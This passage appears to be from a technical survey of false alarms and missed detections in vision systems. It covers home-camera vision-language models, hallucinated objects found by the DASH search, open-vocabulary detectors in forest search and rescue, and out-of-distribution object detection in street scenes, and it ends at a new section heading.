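An earlier test shows that the wording of a request can affect how often a model raises false alarms and how often it misses real events. In *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 whether each of 1,203 home camera videos showed something abnormal, such as a break-in, a fall or a bear in the yard. With a simple question, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 26% of the abnormal videos, and 84% of the videos it reported were in fact abnormal (its precision). When the researchers added definitions and asked it to reason step by step, it found 64%, with almost the same precision. With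 the same change, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found fewer abnormal videos, down from 81% to 60%, while its precision rose from 70% to 83%. A maker that changes its instructions to reduce false alarms therefore has to check what the model now misses.

### Searching for objects that are not there

Whether larger vision-language models solve the problem depends partly on the test images. On POPE, an older benchmark, several models correctly classified absent objects as absent about 95% of the time or more. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) suspected that the models scored this well because POPE uses a small collection of ordinary photographs. They built a program that searches billions of web images for ones that make a model report an absent object.

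The program asks a model, "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and looks for images without a leopard that get the answer "yes". One version starts from 50 descriptions, written by a language model, of scenes that might suggest a leopard. The other uses an image generator and adjusts its input *C* to make the following total as small as possible:

$$L(C) = -\log p_{\text{yes}}(C) - \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{det}}(C)\bigr)$$

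Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the model answers "yes" to the generated image, and $p_{\text{det}}$ is a separate object detector's confidence that the leopard is there. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ is 90% and $p_{\text{det}}$ is 5%, the total is 0.16. Drawing an actual leopard might raise them to 99% and 90%, but the total would rise to 2.31, so the second term penalizes simply adding the animal.

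The program then uses the descriptions or generated images to find similar real photographs. It discards any in which the detector finds even weak signs of the object and, of the rest, keeps those that still get a "yes". It retrieves up to 50 similar photographs for each one it keeps, to check whether the error recurs, and groups the results. For 380 kinds of object and three models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups. When they checked a sample of 3,800 images by hand, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were unclear.

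Some errors came from things that often appear together. One model falsely detected a fireboat in pictures of water cannons. Others were harder to explain. PaliGemma, a small model from Google, falsely detected leopards in pictures of beads. A version of the LLaVA-NeXT model falsely detected dams in pictures of waterfalls, but also in pictures of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. Models with large vocabularies can therefore make errors as odd as those of a camera with four labels.

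Other models made fewer of the same errors. On average, Llama 3.2-VL answered "yes" to 11% of the images that had fooled another model, compared with 56% for the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT. But Llama also recognised fewer of the objects that were present, 80% compared with 87%. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "no", which works like a higher threshold. Making the language model in Qwen2-VL ten times as large hardly changed either figure.

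Augustin and colleagues also retrained PaliGemma on the misleading images, with "no" as the correct answer, and on pictures that did contain the objects. Its accuracy on difficult images that they had checked by hand and kept out of training rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and the model became slightly worse at writing captions. As with pedestrian detectors, training on hard negatives reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

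These figures do not measure how often a home camera would report a person who isn't there. The program is designed to find failures, the main results combine all 380 kinds of object, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The question also names the object, whereas a home camera system might prompt the model for a general description. But if the camera's own software labeled a moth "person" and sent that label to the larger model with the picture, the prompt might be similarly leading.

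### Current models and simple visual questions

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the best ones still make visual mistakes that would surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, with the same task but different wording, objects or layout. At least three of four people had to solve the first question in each family without help.

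The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. By this standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The table shows two of them and two lower-ranked models.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries, all families | All 16 tries, visual families |
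|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random over all tries, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The actual figure is much higher because the model tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Similarly, a camera could mistake the same raccoon for a bear every night or only occasionally.

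Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, according to a language model that classified them, and 72% according to a second model. Misjudged positions, directions or paths caused 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects caused 23%. An object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over was involved in 16% of the wrong answers.

More reasoning helped far less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score for consistent answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. This fits the moth example, since reasoning cannot recover a wing pattern that the camera recorded as plain white. Reasoning might still help a model notice that a person could not have crossed the garden in a third of a second, if the model gets enough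 images.

The test does not measure error rates for home cameras. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so everyday images should be easier, while infrared video may be harder. Camera makers may also choose a smaller, cheaper model to describe millions of clips, and the smallest models in the comparison were far less consistent than the best.

A camera could combine the two approaches by having a vision-language model check each "person" alert before it reaches the owner. If the second model rejected 90% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones in the summer-night example, the owner would get 3.7 true alerts and 0.8 false ones. The share of alerts that are true would rise from 32% to 82%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because images that the detector misclassifies are likely to be difficult for the second model too. The check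 also cannot recover a missed person, because the second model only receives images that the detector reported.

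## Jackets and bags reported as people in forest searches

When a search team flies a drone beneath the trees to find a missing person, a dropped glove or an abandoned bag can show where to search next. Developers cannot list in advance everything a hiker might leave behind, but an open-vocabulary detector lets the operator type in new objects before each flight. The words the operator chooses also affect how often the detector reports a jacket on the ground as a person.

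Kim, Lee and colleagues measured this effect in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. They made a collection called ForestBelongings to match their earlier one, ForestPersons. They laid clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags in forests and filmed them from about the height of a small drone. ForestBelongings has 31,897 images and 39,831 labelled boxes. Clothes on a hiker count as part of the person, so only items lying apart from any body have their own boxes.

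### How a detector matches words to parts of an image

An open-vocabulary detector turns each word on the operator's list into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also produces an embedding for each region of the image. Training on pictures with text brings matching pairs together, so a region that shows a dog ends up with numbers close to those for "dog". Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, give cosine similarity as a typical way to compare a region *r* with a word *t*:

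$$\text{sim}(r,t) = \frac{r \cdot t}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with two numbers per embedding shows the problem.

| Region | Similarity to "person" (1, 0) | Similarity to "clothes" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker in the open (0.9, 0.44) | 0.90 | 0.44 |
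| Jacket on the ground (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hiker behind leaves, mostly jacket visible (0.7, 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.71 |

If "person" is the only word and the threshold is 0.5, the detector reports all three regions as people. If the operator adds "clothes" and the system keeps only the best-matching word for each region, it labels the jacket correctly but also labels the hiker behind the leaves "clothes".

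The operator's list therefore works as a closed label set, however many words the detector was trained on. Miller and colleagues tested seven detectors on 4,952 photographs, listing for each photograph only categories that did not appear in it, so every detection was wrong. They then combined these errors with the correct detections from a normal test. When the threshold was low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, at best about one in five of the detections above it was correct.

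Adding even meaningless words to a detector's word list can reduce its wrong detections. When Miller and colleagues added 100 random strings, such as "braxl", to the list for the OV-DETR detector, many image regions matched a nonsense word better than a real one. As a result, wrong detections fell by 84%, but correct detections also fell by 15%. With another detector, ViLD, the random strings made the scores worse at separating correct detections from wrong ones.

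### Fusing the words with the image, or comparing them separately

Kim and colleagues tested four detectors that use the words in two different ways. OWLv2 processes each word on its own and compares it with each patch of the image. Its "person" score for a patch depends only on the image and the word "person", so adding the word "clothes" cannot change it.

GroundingDINO, GLIP and OmDet-Turbo fuse the whole list of words with the image features before they score any boxes. Adding "clothes" to the list can therefore raise or lower the "person" score for a jacket, depending on what the detector learned in training about how the words relate.

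All four systems could assign more than one word to a region, unlike the system in the invented example. A jacket could receive one box for "person" and another for "clothes", so the extra word could remove a false "person" report only by lowering the "person" score. An operator using OWLv2 could add a rule that drops a "person" box if "clothes" scores higher in the same place, but this might also drop people whose clothes are their most visible feature. The study did not test such a rule.

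### False positives in 4,400 images without people

Kim and colleagues counted false positives on 4,220 test images with belongings but no people, and 180 with neither. They ran each detector once with "person" alone and once with all six words: person, clothes, hat, shoes, gloves and bag. The threshold was 0.25.

They tested the detectors as published and again after adapting them to forests. To adapt them, they trained small sets of additional weights, and in some detectors the final scoring layers, on 90,670 images from the two forest collections. They repeated this three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Every training image came with the full list of six words.

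| Detector | False positives, "person" alone | Share of these on belongings | False positives, six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, before adaptation | 3,977 | 74% | 1,467 |
| GroundingDINO, after | 5,172 | 79% | 301 |
| GLIP, before | 89,942 | 6% | 91,457 |
| GLIP, after | 27,913 | 18% | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo, before | 3,686 | 63% | 2,642 |
| OmDet-Turbo, after | 3,790 | 72% | 1,375 |
| OWLv2, before | 0 | – | 0 |
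| OWLv2, after | 216 | 75% | 216 |

A false positive counts as "on belongings" if its box has an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with a labelled item. When the prompt was only "person", 63% to 79% of the false positives from each of GroundingDINO, OmDet-Turbo and the adapted OWLv2 were on belongings. Naming the belongings in the prompt cut false positives by a factor of 17 for the adapted GroundingDINO, 9 for GLIP and nearly 3 for OmDet-Turbo.

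Before adaptation, GLIP produced about 20 false person detections per image, whether its word list contained only "person" or six words. Most of these boxes (64,146 and 76,357, respectively) were on background and did not overlap any labelled item. OWLv2 gave the same results with both lists, as expected from its design.

Belongings account for a high share of the errors partly because 96% of the test images contained them. Most images from a real search would show only trees and undergrowth. With "person" as the only prompt, the adapted GroundingDINO made about one error on belongings per image that contained any, and 0.19 errors per image on bare background. If a drone took 10,000 images and ten showed belongings, these rates would give about ten errors on belongings and nearly 1,900 on background. Naming the belongings in the prompt would still help, because it also reduced background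 errors in the test, from 822 to 71. At that rate, the drone's 10,000 images would produce about 160 background errors.

### Why the extra words helped

Kim and colleagues suggest that a detector asked to find only people may report a jacket as a person because it has no better label for the jacket. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

The results for the unadapted OmDet-Turbo fit the explanation well. Naming the belongings halved its errors on them, from 2,330 to 1,157, while its errors on bare background rose from 949 to 1,131. If the extra words had simply made the detector less likely to report people, both numbers should have fallen.

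The adapted GLIP fits this explanation less well. Its false positives fell by about 25,000, but those on belongings fell by only about 4,000. Some of the other false positives that disappeared overlapped a belonging too little to be counted with it, so they may have been badly placed boxes around a jacket or bag. But about half of the total drop was on background that touched no labelled item, where "clothes" or "bag" would not have been a better label. Kim and colleagues suggest that fusing more words with the image may also change the detector's predictions in other ways. The random strings that helped OV-DETR also show that extra text can reduce errors without naming the object in the picture.

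The training may also explain part of the drop. The adapted detectors had always received six words, so "person" alone was an unfamiliar input. The adapted GLIP's average precision for people was 50.2 with "person" alone and 67.9 with the full list. For clothes, it was 22.1 with "clothes" alone and 70.3 with the full list. The factor of 17 for GroundingDINO therefore probably overstates how much a longer list would help a detector not trained on it. Before adaptation, the same words cut GroundingDINO's false positives by a factor of 2.7.

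This could also be why adaptation raised GroundingDINO's false positives from 3,977 to 5,172 when "person" was the only word. Nearly all of the increase was on belongings, while errors on bare background hardly changed, from 818 to 822. The detector may have learned to respond more strongly to belongings while relying on the other five words to tell them apart from people. Adapting it with a different list of words for each image would test this, but Kim and colleagues leave that to future work.

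### Clothing as evidence of a person

Another possible reason for the increase is that the detector learned to use clothing as a cue for "person". The boxes around people in ForestPersons include their clothes, and leaves often hide much of the rest. A patch of jacket between branches is therefore good evidence of a person, and a detector that ignored it would miss more people. An empty jacket on the ground can look similar, so the detector may mistake it for a person. Ono's clothing camera, which ignores shape, would presumably make the same error.

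The belongings test does not show which property of clothes causes false positives. Clothes make up 56% of the labelled belongings in the test images, but the published false-positive counts combine them with bags, shoes, hats and gloves. The counts also do not show whether a folded jacket causes fewer errors than one spread out in the shape of a body. That comparison would help to separate the effects of fabric and colour from the effect of outline.

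A small field test suggests that clothing colour matters when the camera is high above the ground. Venkat and Anjali filmed a motionless person from the air, who was very hard to detect in earth colours. When the person wore a bright vest, one of the detector's 16 highest-scoring boxes marked them in up to 100% of images from 90 metres and 95% from 60 metres, though these groups of images were small.

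### How many real people the extra words cost

A word that lowers the "person" score of a jacket can also lower the score of someone wearing one. Kim and colleagues checked this on all 14,980 test images from the two collections, which contain 20,895 boxes around people. They counted the people whom a detector found with "person" alone but missed with a longer list. They tried six longer lists: five that each added one kind of belonging, and one that added all five. The table gives the average loss over the six lists, with the largest loss in brackets.

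| Detector | Threshold 0.25, before adaptation | Threshold 0.25, after | Threshold 0.5, before | Threshold 0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 1.4% (2.3%) | 0.4% (0.8%) | 3.3% (4.7%) | 1.1% (2.3%) |
| GLIP | 0.9% (1.5%) | 0.1% (0.2%) | 2.5% (3.7%) | 0.5% (0.8%) |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3.1% (6.8%) | 0.8% (1.0%) | 11.4% (36.0%) | 1.7% (2.3%) |

At the threshold used to measure false positives, the adapted GroundingDINO lost at most 0.8% of the people it had found, while its false positives fell by 94%. That seems worthwhile, even for a rescue team, and because the images come from videos, a detector that misses someone in one image may find them in the next. But the study does not show whether a higher threshold with "person" alone would have removed as many false positives without losing more people.

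The unadapted OmDet-Turbo was much less safe. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the longer lists made it miss 36% of the people it had found with "person" alone.

The extra words also helped detectors find people they had missed when prompted with "person" alone. At a threshold of 0.25, the adapted GLIP found on average 70% of the people it had missed, GroundingDINO 10% and OmDet-Turbo 5%.

Sometimes a detector no longer labelled someone as a person but still covered them with a box labelled as belongings. With the worst list, this happened to 1.5% of all labelled people in the unadapted OmDet-Turbo at a threshold of 0.25, and to 0.2% or fewer in any detector after adaptation. A searcher would still be alerted to the spot, but might give a dropped jacket lower priority than a person.

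Changing the word for the person could lower average precision more than adding belongings did. When Kim and colleagues replaced "person" with "hiker" in the full list, the unadapted GLIP's average precision for people fell from 56.8 to 22.2. Using "missing person" lowered the adapted GroundingDINO's score from 64.3 to 39.3 but had little effect on the other adapted detectors. An operator who types the most natural description of the target may therefore get much worse results than one who types "person".

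### Why one threshold cannot compare detectors

In the table of false positives, OWLv2 has none before adaptation because its scores were low for everything. At a threshold of 0.5, it did not find any of the labelled people either. Its average precision for people was still 58.0, slightly higher than the 54.3 to 57.8 of the other three detectors, because average precision depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. For example, if one detector gives a person 0.8 and a jacket 0.6, and another gives them 0.16 and 0.12, both rank the person first. At a threshold of 0.25, the first detector reports both the person and the jacket, and the second reports neither.

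The best threshold can vary widely even between detectors trained on the same images. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors on aerial photographs of people in wild terrain and chose the threshold for each that best balanced precision against missed people. The chosen thresholds were 0.99 for Faster R-CNN, 0.65 for RT-DETR and 0.45 for YOLOv11. It would be fairer to compare the forest detectors by setting each threshold so that they all find the same share of people, then counting the false positives.

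As with the British wildlife detector, a threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for YOLO11n at one location to produce a chosen number of false detections per image. At other locations, the same thresholds produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. They then had a larger model running on the ground rescore the 16 best candidates from each image. The share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, and false detections fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image. The drop in false detections is uncertain because it occurred at only six of the 15 locations.

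At two images per second, 0.64 false detections per image is about 77 a minute for each drone. Many would be repeated detections of the same rock or bush, so the operator might have fewer than 77 places to check.

### False alarms in real searches

In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker, most false alarms were natural objects. Researchers ran a detector on 18,759 images from drone videos. On a standard collection of aerial images, the detector had found 84% of the people, and 79% of its detections were correct. In the real search, according to Venkat and Anjali, it labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team and produced no useful lead. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that the researchers passed four images to search teams, and that an injured hiker might not have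 a normal silhouette and would probably be covered in dirt, twigs and leaves.

German police faced a similar problem in 2025 while searching a forest for a murder suspect. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes how an aircraft photographed the area from about 300 metres. Helped by software that marked unusual colours, 160 volunteers examined 10,659 images and reported 405 findings. Police checked 238 of them on foot. One was an old barrel filled with soil, and another was a tarpaulin shelter that children may have built. None led to the suspect, whose body was later found about 200 metres from where the flight plan ended.

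Nathan and colleagues then tested several automatic methods on the findings. Less than 3.5% of the pixels flagged by neural networks that look for unusual image regions were correct, though the share of reported places that were correct may differ. The researchers also trained YOLOv12 to detect people, shelters and other objects, and concluded that it had failed completely because its confidence never exceeded 2.6%. They may well be right, given how little of each object was visible. But a detector can give low scores and still rank objects well, as OWLv2 shows, and the published results do not include YOLOv12's average precision.

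Glare can make a detector raise more false alarms and miss more people. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added simulated sun glare on water to 862 test images, Faster R-CNN's false positives rose from 33 to 655, and the share of people it found fell from 88% to 63%.

A search system can also treat belongings, such as a jacket on the ground, as correct detections and leave searchers to decide whether anyone is wearing them. For *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Liu, Kyere and colleagues (2026) worked with a volunteer rescue team in Alaska, where missing people often wear camouflage or earth colours. Their camera, like Ono's, relies on narrow bands of light, and it can distinguish camouflaged fishing gear from moss of a similar colour. The software marks pixels that differ from their surroundings and keeps only dense clusters. This removes isolated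 errors but can also remove small or partly hidden items. In one scene, 56% of the system's detections were objects that the rescue team had chosen as clues, and it found 55% of those objects. In the other, 99% of its detections were correct, but it found only 29% of the objects.

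## Street-scene detectors trained to recognise unknown objects

The makers of a driver-assistance system cannot list everything that might end up on a road, unlike a search team, which can name jackets and bags before a flight because it knows roughly what hikers carry. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore trained detectors to draw boxes around objects outside the usual road classes and label them "unknown". For training, they used an image generator to add penguins, sofas and other out-of-place objects to photographs of real streets.

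Older methods look for signs of unfamiliarity in the output of an ordinary network, without training it on unknown objects.

### Judging unfamiliarity from the scores

The simplest method, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, takes the highest softmax share and rejects the input if that share is below a cutoff. But the softmax ignores how high the raw scores are overall. The *energy score*, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, also takes the size of the raw scores $z_i$ into account:

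$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

High raw scores give a low energy, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar object. Subtracting 8 from every raw score raises the energy by 8. The table shows invented examples for a detector with three classes.

| Object | Raw scores (person, vehicle, animal) | Share for "person" | Energy | Confidence cutoff of 95% | Energy cutoff of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in clear view | 7, 1, 1 | 99.5% | −7.0 | Accepted | Accepted |
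| Unknown object | 3, −1.5, −1 | 97.1% | −3.0 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Person half hidden by leaves | 4, 0, 0 | 96.5% | −4.0 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Shop-window dummy | 6.5, 1, 0.5 | 99.3% | −6.5 | Accepted | Accepted |

The energy cutoff rejects the unknown object, which the confidence cutoff accepts, but it also rejects the half-hidden person. A cutoff of −3.5 would keep that person and still reject the unknown object, but no energy cutoff could keep that person and reject the dummy.

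The energy score can also do worse than the softmax. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, tested both on a YOLO detector trained on 20 everyday classes. They set each cutoff to keep 95% of the detections on ordinary test images, then ran the detector on pictures meant to contain only unknown objects. The softmax method accepted 72% of the detections on those pictures, and the energy score accepted 93%. KNN, which measures how far an object's features are from the nearest stored examples, accepted 54%.

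### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network is inherently overconfident. A *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network computes a single linear formula. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, each with its own formula.

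Suppose we multiply an input *x* by an ever larger number α. The inputs move outwards along a straight line, which can't leave a region and later return to it, because the regions are convex. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one. From then on, the raw score for class *k* is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. Unless two classes have identical weights there, the gap between the highest score and the others grows with α for almost every *x*, and the softmax share of the leading class approaches 100%. If the three scores are 0.2α, 0.1α and 0, for example, the leading class gets 37% at α = 1, 67% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. The energy score doesn't help here either, because at α = 100 the energy is −20, which would count as very familiar.

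Real images only partly meet the conditions of the theorem. Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1, so a pixel value of 0.5 can at most double. An image therefore can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a confident answer for any real photograph.

Hein and colleagues tested whether networks are still overconfident under this limit on pixel values. They multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class, then reset every value above 1 to 1. With four ordinary networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. For the network trained on pictures of house numbers, the typical factor was 28, which sets about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum. Valid images can therefore cause extreme overconfidence, but these images were nearly white patterns of noise rather than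 pictures of real things such as moths or statues.

The theorem also assumes a softmax. In a detector that uses a sigmoid for each class, the same growth would push the score for "person" towards 1 if $v_k \cdot x$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a specially constructed extra class to the network's output and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes on inputs far from the training data. A shop-window dummy may be very close to the training data, so the guarantee may not cover it.

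### Comparing features instead of scores

In an example from Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, a detector reports a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Their method ignores this confidence and compares the features *z* inside the box with the average features $\mu_c$ of each known class:

$$d = \min_c \, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

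The matrix Σ describes how the features of known objects usually vary, so a difference in a highly variable feature counts less. The features come from a layer before the parts of the network specific to the known classes, since those parts may discard information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse.

The distance also depends on how large a box is and whether the image border cuts it off, so the method ranks each box only against boxes of known objects that are similar in both respects. The giraffe's rank was 0.002, meaning that almost none of the comparable objects fitted the known classes as badly. A real horse had a rank of 0.92.

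If the method rejects every object with a rank below 0.05, it should wrongly reject at most about 5% of known objects, whatever their size. This holds only if new objects come from the same distribution as the stored ones. Somersaulting people do not, so the method could reject far more than 5% of them.

With a detector trained on street scenes, the method rated a known object as more familiar than an unknown one in 95.1% to 97.5% of random pairs. The standard benchmark used for these results takes its known and unknown objects from different photograph collections, so a program might succeed partly by telling the collections apart. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which the advantage of an earlier method, VOS, largely disappeared when both kinds of object came from the same collection.

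*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* takes another approach, using an image generator to check the detector's label. The reasoning is that the generator learned a different task, so its output should be inconsistent with the detector's on unfamiliar objects.

All these methods check only boxes the detector has already drawn, so they can reject a moth labelled "person" but cannot recover an object the detector treated as background.

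### Training on examples of the unknown

*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds unfamiliar images to the training data. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, give the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f(x),y)\bigr] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\bigl[\text{KL}(f(x'),U)\bigr]$$

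The first term is the usual penalty for giving a low share to the correct label *y* of a known image *x*. The second measures how far the network's shares for an unfamiliar image *x′* are from *U*, in which every class gets the same share. For the unknown object in the three-class example, this penalty is 0.95, and it falls to zero if "person", "vehicle" and "animal" each get a third. The number λ sets how much the unfamiliar images count.

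How well a network handles unfamiliar objects depends on which unfamiliar images it is trained on. Hein and colleagues trained a network on small photographs in ten categories, plus noise images that had been slightly altered to raise its confidence as much as possible. Its average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. On photographs from a collection with 100 other categories, it was still 76%, so training on noise taught the network little about unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

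### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Ilyas and colleagues used more realistic examples. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and got 90, including kangaroos, raccoons, desks, shoes, tyres and cardboard. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint these into photographs taken from cars, either in place of a labelled vehicle or on an empty stretch of road. It repainted an enlarged area around each spot so that the new object would blend in.

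The generator did not always follow instructions. It sometimes painted another car where it should have painted a penguin, and sometimes it painted nothing recognisable. The researchers therefore had GroundingDINO, one of the open-vocabulary detectors from the forest tests, check the result:

- If it found the requested object, they kept the object and replaced the original box with a tighter one.
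- If it found a new version of the original object, they restored the original picture and label.
- If it found nothing, they deleted the box.

Of the 9,952 cars that the generator was supposed to replace, it painted 1,307 as cars again. Without this check, the training data labelled these as unknown objects, and average precision for cars was 51.0 instead of 54.7. Tightening the boxes had a larger effect. In one test, it raised average precision for unknown objects from 1.3 to 46.9.

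The main training set had 10,702 images, with 82,197 boxes around known objects and 15,604 around unknown ones. The seven known classes were pedestrians, bicycles and five kinds of motor vehicle or trailer. Ilyas and colleagues added "unknown" as an eighth class and trained the detectors to find and label unknown objects in the same way as known ones. The original form of outlier exposure instead trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown an unknown object, and provides no box.

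The researchers trained GroundingDINO and two versions of DINO-DETR, a detector with a fixed list of classes. One version extracted features with ResNet-50, and the other with Swin-L, a larger network.

### Results on real obstacles

The test images contained real objects. RoadObstacle and Fishyscapes show streets from a driver's viewpoint, often with small objects on the road. RoadAnomaly has pictures from the web, taken from more varied viewpoints and sometimes showing groups of unusual objects, such as a flock of sheep. The table shows average precision for unknown objects after training on the main set and additional street scenes from German cities.

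| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-vocabulary detector, without this training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| UGainS, which looks for regions of uncertain pixels | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| GroundingDINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

All three trained detectors beat the open-vocabulary baseline on every set, although the ResNet-50 version barely did so on RoadObstacle. Distant objects remained difficult. On RoadAnomaly, the ResNet-50 version had an average precision of 60.9 for objects that appeared large and 3.7 for those that appeared small.

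Ilyas and colleagues also counted detections from three detectors trained on the same seven classes of known objects. The first learned only those classes. The second, VOS, also learned from invented feature values that stood for unknown objects, but not from pictures of them. The third also learned from the painted objects. The counts include detections on LostAndFound, a collection of images of small road hazards.

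| Training | RoadObstacle: found, of 557 | False positives | RoadAnomaly: found, of 731 | False positives | LostAndFound: found, of 1,928 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 | 553 | 3,932 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 | 334 | 921 |
| Painted objects | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

For the detector that knew only seven classes, any box around an unusual object counted as finding it, even with a label such as "car". It still missed about three quarters of the objects on RoadObstacle. In that setting, an ordinary detector overlooks most unknown objects instead of mistaking them for something it knows. (The false positives in the first row are probably too high as a measure of error, because a correctly detected car also counted as a false report of an unknown object.)

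The detector trained on painted objects found 85% of the unusual objects on RoadObstacle, but half of its "unknown" reports there were wrong. On RoadAnomaly, about three quarters were wrong. Braking hard for every such report would be dangerous, but a car could slow down or check with another sensor instead.

Earlier researchers had doubted that a single extra class could cover objects unlike those in training. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues removed from training the 20 kinds of painted object that also appeared in the test sets. The ResNet-50 version's average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. GroundingDINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but 4.1 when they instead removed 20 kinds absent from the tests. The detectors could therefore detect kinds of object they had not been trained on, and the variety of training objects seemed to matter more than whether they matched those in the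 test sets.

A detector can learn to overlook objects that appear unlabelled in its training images. In a further experiment, the researchers left those 20 kinds of object in the images but removed their boxes, so training treated them as background. Average precision on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0 to 20.0 for the ResNet-50 version and from 29.3 to 20.1 for GroundingDINO. Both falls were much larger than when the objects were absent.

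### The cost to ordinary detection

The extra class made the ResNet-50 version slightly worse at finding known objects. Its average precision over the seven classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8. It fell by 0.9 points for pedestrians, 3.5 for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers. The generator had replaced many bicycles and trailers, leaving fewer examples to learn from, but it had replaced no pedestrians. The smaller loss for pedestrians may come from competition with the "unknown" class.

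The published scores do not show how many pedestrians the detector labelled "unknown", or how many objects it stopped mistaking for pedestrians, because average precision combines both errors. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for unknown objects, comes closer to showing this. It counts the objects a detector overlooks separately from those it assigns to a known class.

Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy on known objects by using fewer painted objects. With a quarter of the altered images, the loss was only 0.4 points, and average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.4, compared with 48.7 for the full set. Between the first and fourth passes through the training data, average precision for known objects rose from about 34 to 41, but on LostAndFound it fell from 36.1 to 27.5. A developer who stops training when pedestrian detection is at its best may therefore get a detector that is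 worse at detecting unknown objects than it was earlier in training.

### Teaching YOLO to ignore lookalikes

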